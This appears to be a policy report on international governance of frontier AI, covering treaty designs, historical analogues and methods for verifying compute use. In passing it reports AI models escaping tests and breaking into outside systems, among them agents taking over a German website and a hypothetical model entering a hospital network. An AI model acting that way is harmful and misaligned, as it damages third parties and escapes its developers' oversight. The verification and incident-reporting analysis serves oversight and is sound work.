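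American officials mostly talk as if they are in the second game. Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual race is most likely when the two sides are nearly level.

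In both games, each state also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but Trump may not. At the UN in September, he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses, and said the US would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". A leader who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to accept a limit on development, even if inspectors could reliably verify compliance.

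States' incentives can change with the subject, though. A state gives up little by warning a rival about an escaped model, and the warning protects both sides. A limit on how fast companies improve their models, however, puts the American lead at risk. This may be why the United States and China could agree on incident warnings and on human involvement in military decisions, even as Bessent insisted in the CNBC interview reported by Reuters that American laboratories must stay ahead.

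### What governments and companies want

The US administration objects to global institutions more than to common practices. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance must be local because it has to fit the needs of particular people. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades.

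Yet the US seems open to common practices if it writes them. It endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, and in November Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods with China. Earlier in the year, he had described the aim as putting American practices and values in place and then rolling them "out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted there would be talks if China were ahead.

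A stronger argument against early common rules is that they would lock in mistakes, because amending a treaty usually requires many governments to agree again. Even Anthropic's chief executive, who now wants to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A treaty from that year would probably have set a compute threshold, as laws of the period did, and better training methods would have weakened it ever since. This is a good reason to keep numbers and named tests out of a treaty, but only a weak argument against a duty to report escaped models, because that duty does not depend on any particular test.

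China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In July Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. In Shenzhen he called for coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). However, neither statement commits Chinese developers to outside inspection.

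China also links safety to its dispute with the US over chips. The state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as a way to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China therefore has reason to prefer bodies in which every country has a voice, and to distrust safety rules that are tied to export controls.

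The EU and the middle powers that signed the Call for Control in September want common standards and possibly a new institution. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The EU also wants frontier developers elsewhere to face the same duties it already imposes on their rivals. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information on emerging dangers and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

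The United Kingdom's position is less clear. It was not an original signatory of the Call for Control. It also declined to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Its record suggests that it prefers cooperation between testing institutes, where it has more to offer than most countries.

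Several leading companies want stronger safety measures than the White House does. Amodei proposes that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. His possible deals with China range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down. He, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The companies are not unanimous, since Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call.

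Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Those aims can be compatible, because a country with a large lead can slow down and still stay ahead. But to Beijing the plan looks like a request to accept second place, and China has little reason to join on those terms.

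Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies and is preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown that also bound its rivals could protect its position. Its promise to admit evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same is better evidence of sincerity than its support for a treaty that nobody has drafted.

### What the US could ratify

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to warn each other. The US has no such federal rule, partly because Congress has not settled whether federal law should displace state law on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption.

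At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that companies need one national standard. He cited state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict collecting the information needed to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed a proposed three-year block on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

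A treaty would raise the same dispute, because a treaty, or the statute that implements it, overrides conflicting US state law, so US states with strong rules would oppose a weak treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the treaty as a minimum that US states may exceed, which is how the revised FRONTIER Act would treat state law.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those majorities are too small to pass most laws without Republican help. The table assumes every member votes and all Democrats vote together.

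| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster, by which a Senate minority blocks most bills | 60 in the Senate | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | Up to 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate |
| Approve a treaty | 67 in the Senate | 11, if the president submits the treaty |

The third row is the hardest, because Congress cannot negotiate a treaty or force a president to ratify one, and Trump holds office until January 2029. However, a president can make an executive agreement without a Senate vote if existing law gives him the authority, and the incident channel with China required no vote. The next president can usually abandon such deals, though.

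The elections change the likely content of federal law. The Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings and document requests from early 2027 and suggests that Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The developers can decline for now, but from January those committees will have subpoena power.

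Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, so a narrow reporting duty attached to a defence bill that Congress has to pass may have a better chance than a comprehensive law. Nobody on the December panel was confident of a comprehensive law within a year. A reporting duty alone would meet Triolo's first condition.

### Secrets, armies and inspectors

Some test results are too sensitive for rivals to share in full. A government that tells a rival exactly how a model attacked a power grid gives that rival a method of attack and may reveal weaknesses in its own grid. It could share only the conclusion, such as that the model can attack industrial equipment without human help. The rival might not believe a reassuring conclusion, but it has more reason to believe a warning, because a government gains little by exaggerating the danger of its own company's model. Secrecy therefore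 keeps rivals from accepting each other's most sensitive tests as proof of safety, but they can still exchange incident warnings, and allies that already share intelligence can cooperate more closely.

Trade secrets are easier to manage. Evaluators may see training methods and model weights worth billions of dollars, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators in. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator from the developer's own country could share its findings abroad without revealing the secrets. This would not satisfy a government that distrusts the evaluator. Trade secrets therefore limit who can inspect a company, but they need not stop states from agreeing on what the company must do.

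Military use is a harder obstacle, because armies and intelligence agencies want the same models that companies sell. Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. No government is likely to let a rival examine a model that its own spies use. The usual answer is to exempt military work, as the Council of Europe's convention does. A rule on testing commercial products can still work with that exemption, but the exemption would probably defeat a ban on developing a dangerous ability, because a developer could continue the banned project under a defence contract.

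States can also be reluctant to admit inspectors, who may be spies or be suspected of spying. In the early 1960s the US and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to end nuclear tests. The US asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not cover underground tests, the kind that was hard to detect from a distance.

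The New Indian Express draws a discouraging lesson for AI, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. That is a serious objection to a limit on AI's self-improvement. But the treaty also shows that rivals who reject each other's inspectors can still agree on rules they can check without inspections. Distrust therefore blocks the more ambitious agreements until the technical means of checking improve.

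### Dependence and access

Most countries depend on American companies for their most capable AI and on American chips to run their own systems. In its international AI strategy, the Dutch government calls Europe's reliance on a few foreign providers an economic and security risk. In June, the US government briefly cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, which showed that it can withdraw access without notice.

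Cooperating with Washington does not guarantee access to advanced chips either. Singapore signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Washington announced a rule requiring licences to ship these chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips abroad, but it also gave dependent countries a reason to avoid offending Washington.

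American companies, in turn, depend on foreign customers. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the US. A large group of countries could therefore make safety tests a condition of sale. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. A small country that tried this alone would mostly hurt itself, so countries that depend on American AI have a reason to act as a group. But even a large group could not easily control what a developer does inside an American data centre.

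Poorer countries fear that safety rules will become a reason to deny them AI. The fear is reasonable, since American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June. Kratsios uses the same concern to argue against global rules. India, which hosted the February summit, has tried to move the discussion away from the US-China race. An outside expert quoted in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* said India rejects that race more confidently than any other country.

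The best reply is that rules for frontier developers would apply directly to only a handful of rich companies. Hospitals and small firms that use these companies' models would have no new duties, though they might wait longer for new releases. The countries that signed the Call for Control promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. If they break that promise, many poorer countries will stay out of a universal agreement. Those poorer countries could not prevent a smaller agreement, because few of them have frontier developers.

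Some critics think even a smaller agreement would fail. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei described cooperation in a June essay mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that a group that excludes much of the world will struggle to verify compliance or be seen as legitimate.

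The argument about legitimacy is strong if the group expects outsiders to follow its rules. The argument about verification applies mainly to developers outside the group, because members can inspect their own developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta built the models that broke into outside systems in 2026, so American rules on how developers contain their tests could have reduced that danger without China's agreement.

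## What would a stronger international regime need?

Better American rules alone would not have warned Germany when OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May 2026. For German officials to hear of such a case in time, the two governments would have to agree on which models the rules cover, what developers must do, and who passes a report to whom. Someone would also have to notice if American officials failed to pass on the report, and Germany would need a stronger response than a complaint in that case.

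### Eight tasks

The table divides those needs into tasks and lists the weakest arrangement that would work for each, assuming every member has a regulator with legal power over its own developers. The United States still lacks one at the federal level.

| Task | Weakest version that would still work | What goes wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| Define covered models | One compute threshold for all members, and a right to add a model that tests show to be dangerous | Developers are covered in one country and exempt in the next |
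| Set minimum duties | Contain dangerous tests, monitor agents, protect weights and report escapes, starting before release | Accidents inside the company stay outside the rules |
| Share incident reports | The regulator that gets a report passes it within days to any country whose systems the model entered | Victims depend on the press |
| Recognise tests | Members accept each other's measurements, but each decides what risk it will tolerate | Developers repeat the same test in every country |
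| Check compliance | Outside reviewers examine whether each national regulator has the powers and staff it claims, and uses them | A law on paper counts as compliance |
| Respond to breaches | A public finding, a deadline for repair, and the loss of one benefit if the deadline passes | Every penalty needs a new political decision |
| Revise thresholds | A technical committee changes the numbers unless members vote the change down | Each change waits for every parliament |
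| Attract outsiders | Full reports, shared test results and easier market access for members only; urgent warnings for everyone | Staying out costs nothing |

Governments have previously accepted a duty to warn each other. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The convention does not provide for inspectors or fines. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want similar reports when an AI model causes serious harm on their territory.

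*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it examined. An international regime could still work with such exemptions if they covered military uses but not the companies that supply the military. A model sold to the public would then stay under the rules even if an army also bought it.

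Compute thresholds also weaken with time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 (3^4) in four years, and a training run just under a limit of 10^26 operations could then produce a model that would take about 8×10^27 operations today.

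The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows its parties to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new ratification. The change binds all parties if two thirds of them approve it, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could adjust its compute threshold in the same way and leave new kinds of duties to the slower process of ratification.

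### Common standards and mutual recognition

The lightest design lets each country keep its own law while accepting test results from the others. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a US agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. The US would need some such agency first, because its law does not currently require any tests that allies could recognise.

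The EU and the US assessed each other's inspectorates and then agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, while each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. Countries could make a similar arrangement for AI.

1. Members agree on methods for a few dangers that they all worry about, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.
2. Each member names a testing body, and the bodies test the same models to see whether they get the same results.
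3. A developer has its model tested once, at home, and sends the results abroad in a standard form.
4. Other members accept the measurements. They may still demand extra safeguards or refuse the model.
5. If a testing body becomes unreliable, the others stop accepting its results until it improves.

Developers have a reason to lobby their governments to join this arrangement because it saves them from repeating expensive tests. The danger is that they will look for the most lenient tester. Joint exercises can expose a laboratory that measures badly, but not one that measures well in the exercises and then skips awkward tests for a national champion.

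The only penalty under mutual recognition is that duplicate testing resumes. That would annoy a developer but do little to sway a government that had decided to protect it, so mutual recognition suits countries that already trust each other.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger regime, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries. To qualify, a country would have to write the IAIO's minimum standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. The regime would not cover AI that states build for their armies and intelligence services.

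In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country requires licences at three points.

- A developer needs one for each model above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10^24 operations. It must describe the data, the training procedure and the hardware in advance, and it or a third party must evaluate the risks.
- The company itself needs one if it trains large models. It must show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed earlier rules.
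- A data centre needs one above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. It must account for its chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

A company that wanted to train a model secretly would therefore need a data centre willing to risk its own licence.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on governments. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stricter version, a country must write both bans into its own law to get a certificate. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, so each government waits for another to go first. With the bans already in law, they would apply automatically, and a government would need to make an effort not to enforce them.

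Some evidence supports using trade in this way. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance did better. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version would be harder to launch, and that if one major market left, others could follow.

They also argue that world trade law permits such bans under its exceptions for safety and national security, as long as the bans are not disguised protectionism. The breadth of the import ban is a bigger problem. Engineers and programmers in most industries now use AI, so a ban on every product made with uncertified AI at any stage would cover a large share of world trade, and customs officers would have no way to identify those products. A workable ban would probably have to be limited to the models themselves and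 the services that run on them.

The design protects trade secrets by leaving company inspections to national regulators, so officials from rival countries never need to see how a developer trains its models. A country without the money or expertise for a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though its own courts and officials would still have to impose any penalty.

### A treaty that halts training

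Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty therefore aims to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations.

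Under the draft, developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to carry out training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Owners of AI chips would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into a monitored facility within 120 days. This limit would slow secret training, because 16 H100s running at full speed, about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned 10^24.

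Governments would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but consider it necessary, because better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. It is also the most intrusive part of the regime, since officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations.

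The US and China would form an executive council that acts only when both agree. In an emergency, a technical body under it could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If one country suspected another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre.

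The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice, on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft instead requires the council's consensus for an inspection to go ahead, so either China or the US could veto an inspection of itself. Each would still gather its own intelligence and receive all the technical body's information, but the country under suspicion could keep inspectors out of the suspected site.

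A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues admit that few governments would sign such an agreement today. They suggest starting with declarations and information sharing, then adding secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then setting binding limits. The US–China incident channel agreed in September fits the early stages of this plan.

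Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance justifies a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would be giving up decades of medical and economic benefits to avoid a much smaller risk, and would have more reason to fear the war that the enforcement clause might start.

Governments could also regulate how companies work without capping what they build. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 18 November 2026) that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. For example, an inspector can check whether a developer isolated a test network, even if governments disagree about how dangerous the model is. Such rules fit the certification design well, but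 they would not satisfy MIRI, because a company can follow every procedure and still build something it cannot control.

### What made earlier regimes work

Advocates of AI treaties often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The system works because bomb material is scarce, hard to make and possible to count, and because the nuclear powers all want to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

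Inspectors can measure nuclear material to check that none is missing, but an AI model can be copied in minutes without changing the original. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the recognized nuclear powers from most inspections, and a similar exemption for the leading AI countries would leave out the US and China. Even with measurable material, the International Atomic Energy Agency missed secret sites in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions.

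The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is closer to what Trager and colleagues have in mind. It audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publicises serious failures, but it cannot ground planes and leaves enforcement to other countries. The US can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO's standards, and China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if the licences meet those standards. ICAO also helps countries meet its standards. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from several countries trained its officials.

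Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft probably explain much of the decline. Aviation also has two advantages that AI lacks. Experts largely agree on what safe flying requires, and a foreign plane has to land, which gives the host country a chance to refuse it. An AI model can attack a foreign network from a data centre in its home country.

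The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows that an international body can put pressure on countries without a treaty. Members review one another's laws and check whether the laws achieve 11 practical outcomes. Countries that do badly go on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks then check transactions with those countries more closely or avoid them, so a listing costs a country money even before any government acts.

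According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though nobody knows with confidence how much money laundering this prevented. A similar regime for AI would lack an industry that reacts to a country's listing as banks do. A company that gets a cheap, capable model from a listed country has little reason to give it up unless legally required to.

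The Montreal Protocol relied on trade more directly. Its parties stopped buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them. Developing countries got extra time and a fund to cover their costs. Every UN member eventually joined. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals, that substitutes were being developed, and that a laboratory could identify the chemicals in a shipment. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no safer substitute that does the same work, and nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developer followed the rules.

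### When a member fails to investigate

Suppose that countries A and B are both certified members of the IAIO. A company in A is testing how well a new model can hack when the model escapes and spends three days inside a hospital network in B. The company tells A's regulator, but A's government is proud of the company and has the regulator close the case.

1. **Who learns of it.** A's regulator knows from the start. The hospital may know that somebody broke in, but not that it was a model. Trager and colleagues would have countries open their regulatory systems to the IAIO, but they do not require them to forward each incident report. The IAIO might therefore learn nothing until B traces the attack, an employee speaks out or an auditor finds the closed file.
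2. **Who gets the evidence.** The IAIO asks A for the records. A replies that they contain trade secrets. Since the design keeps international staff away from companies' secrets, this is a plausible reply, and the case could stall here for months. If A had let the IAIO monitor its companies, the organisation would have its own information, but a country with a national champion is unlikely to make that choice.
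3. **Who decides.** The IAIO has to judge whether A can reliably enforce the rules, and one closed file may not settle that. Trager and colleagues describe how a country earns a certificate but set out no procedure for taking it away. If the board reserves seats for the most advanced AI countries, A may help to decide its own case.
4. **What penalty follows.** Once A loses its certificate, the other members' laws block its AI products and, if they chose to control exports too, its chip supply. For a small country this would be ruinous. If A is the United States, the other members would be cutting off the models that their own companies and hospitals use, so they would look hard for a reason not to decertify it.

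B could refuse the company's models on its own authority without waiting for any of this. The United Kingdom acted alone in a similar way in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed. Refusing the models would be quick, but B may be too small a market for the company to care.

A better procedure would remove most of the delays. Members should have to send incident reports directly to the affected country, and a country under review should not vote. A has little reason to reopen the file if nobody dares to withdraw its certificate, so the first penalty should be small enough for other members to use even against a powerful country. For example, they could refuse to recognise A's tests of new models. The penalty should start when a deadline passes, unless the other members vote to stop it.

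### A small club or every country

The number of countries a regime needs depends on its purpose. Two countries are enough for incident warnings, and the few with frontier developers are enough for rules on containing tests. But a halt needs almost everyone who could build a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the US and China both stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

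Trager and colleagues expect a club of a few friendly governments to agree quickly and, because its members trust each other, to share more information. But they expect countries outside the club to be less willing to follow rules they had no part in writing. A country could accept modest global standards and also agree to stricter ones with its allies. A working club might also speed up global talks, since its members could go ahead without the countries holding up a deal.

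The governments that signed the Call for Control could start a club without Washington or Beijing. Some of them govern large markets, and the EU already has legal power over the models sold in its market. The Netherlands, which also signed, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The club could therefore threaten chip supplies as well as market access, but the Dutch government would be very unlikely to use the chip threat against the United States. The club's influence over American developers would therefore come mainly from its control over access to customers.

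Poorer countries need a different reason to join, and the Montreal fund is the best model. An AI regime could pay for testing laboratories and give members discounted computing power or early access to defensive tools. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO or a sister organisation share safe AI technology, and the MIRI draft offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such benefits need firm budgets, because poorer countries have heard general promises of access before.

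### Who would hold the power

The MIRI draft would formally put the US and China in charge of everyone else. They would be the council's only members at first, and any amendment they agreed on would bind all the other parties. If one of them bombed a third country's data centre, the council would review the attack, but the attacker could block a finding against itself. Companies would also keep the powerful models they had already trained, while newcomers could not train equivalents. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks, but a country with no frontier models would see the treaty as making that lead permanent.

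Certification does less to lock in the current leaders, because a newcomer that meets the standards may train what it likes. Licences would still favour rich companies, and two of the proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft. Board seats for the most advanced countries would at least change hands as their industries advance or decline. A fairer arrangement would follow the Montreal Protocol and require separate majorities among countries with frontier developers and among those without, so that neither group could rewrite the rules alone.

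A more basic objection is that nobody should have this much control over a technology that everyone uses. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argues that a licensing regime would concentrate power too much, and doubts that one body could understand all the risks. Ball helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that states will take more control of frontier AI for security reasons, but warns that trusting them blindly could allow them to entrench their power. Both write about the US, but the problem would be worse in an international body because voters cannot remove it.

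Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little to justify surveillance of researchers if superintelligence is far away or impossible. A more modest regime, in which reviewers audit national regulators, is easier to defend because the reviewers would own no models and give no orders to companies, and any government could publish its disagreement with them.

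Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could help decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits, a question that experts have no special authority to answer. It would depend on governments to carry out its decisions, so a country could ignore any it disliked unless a treaty gave the assembly a defined role, such as approving any increase in the compute threshold.

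## How could compliance be checked across borders?

Governments that join an agreement on frontier AI need a way to verify that the others are keeping their promises. A verifier might check how much computing a developer used, what the developer used it for, and whether the required safeguards were in place. The amount of computing is the easiest to check, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can count or measure. Checking what the computing was used for is harder, because a verifier has to examine the work itself, which companies and armies want to keep secret. Safeguards are harder still to check, because many depend on what staff do every day.

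### Counting the computation

A simple formula gives the size of a training run:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), performs about 3.1×10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days.

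An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 32,000 of them would use roughly 22 megawatts before cooling. For comparison, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts, for training BLOOM, an older open model.

The formula also exposes implausible claims. If a company ran all 32,000 chips for 90 days but declared a training run of only 10^25 operations, that run would account for only nine days of computing, and the company would have to explain the other 81.

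This signal weakens as training methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a developer could match the 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.1×10^25 operations. About 3,600 chips could do that in 90 days using 2.5 megawatts, a load that would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together do a large run, so verifiers may have to watch fairly small data centres. Seven such sites would hold enough chips for the 10^26 run. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but verifiers can't assume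 that a frontier run will always need a single large data centre.

A count of training operations also leaves out computing done after release. A finished model can often solve harder problems with more computing time per answer, so an agreement that limits only training would miss some of the growth in what models can do.

### Finding the chips

These calculations are useful only if the verifier knows where the chips are, because even perfect monitoring of a known data centre reveals nothing about a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between checking how known data centres are used and checking that nobody has hidden ones.

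Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced chips in 2023. A registry could give each chip an identity when it leaves the plant and record every owner and location until the chip is destroyed. No such international registry exists, but Ansari thinks building one would take only ordinary engineering. Sales and customs records are already available.

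Recent American experience shows the limits of those records. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released in November by a House committee chairman show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of them had shipped by then. If these chips matched those in the example above, they could support 27 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations, so a verifier who mistook approvals for deliveries would greatly overestimate the buyers' computing power.

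Records are also less reliable after the first sale. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

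Location checks could help fill this gap. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on keeping a secret key safe inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need better protection against tampering.

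Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that helps establish where its chips operate. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company will require some cloud providers outside the United States to install it, and plans physical checks after delivery. It has not announced penalties for customers who refuse.

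The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking on exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* says the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act and the Senate's defence bill included a companion version. Lawmakers were still circulating revised text in November. Even if the Act becomes law, a system that an American company runs for American officials would not let China check American data centres.

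Satellites can help find unregistered data centres. They can photograph construction, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large site. But neither heat nor electricity use shows whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

### Inspections and electrical signals

Inspectors could start work immediately in any country that admitted them. They could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none left. They would learn much less about what the chips were computing, because permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that an inspector could tell apart (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025).

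A running chip's power draw can reveal what kind of work it is doing. During training, a model repeatedly processes data and updates its weights, whereas during inference a finished model answers questions without updating them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could detect the difference. They clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

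The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, until the researchers added another rule that raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would lose time even if nobody caught them.

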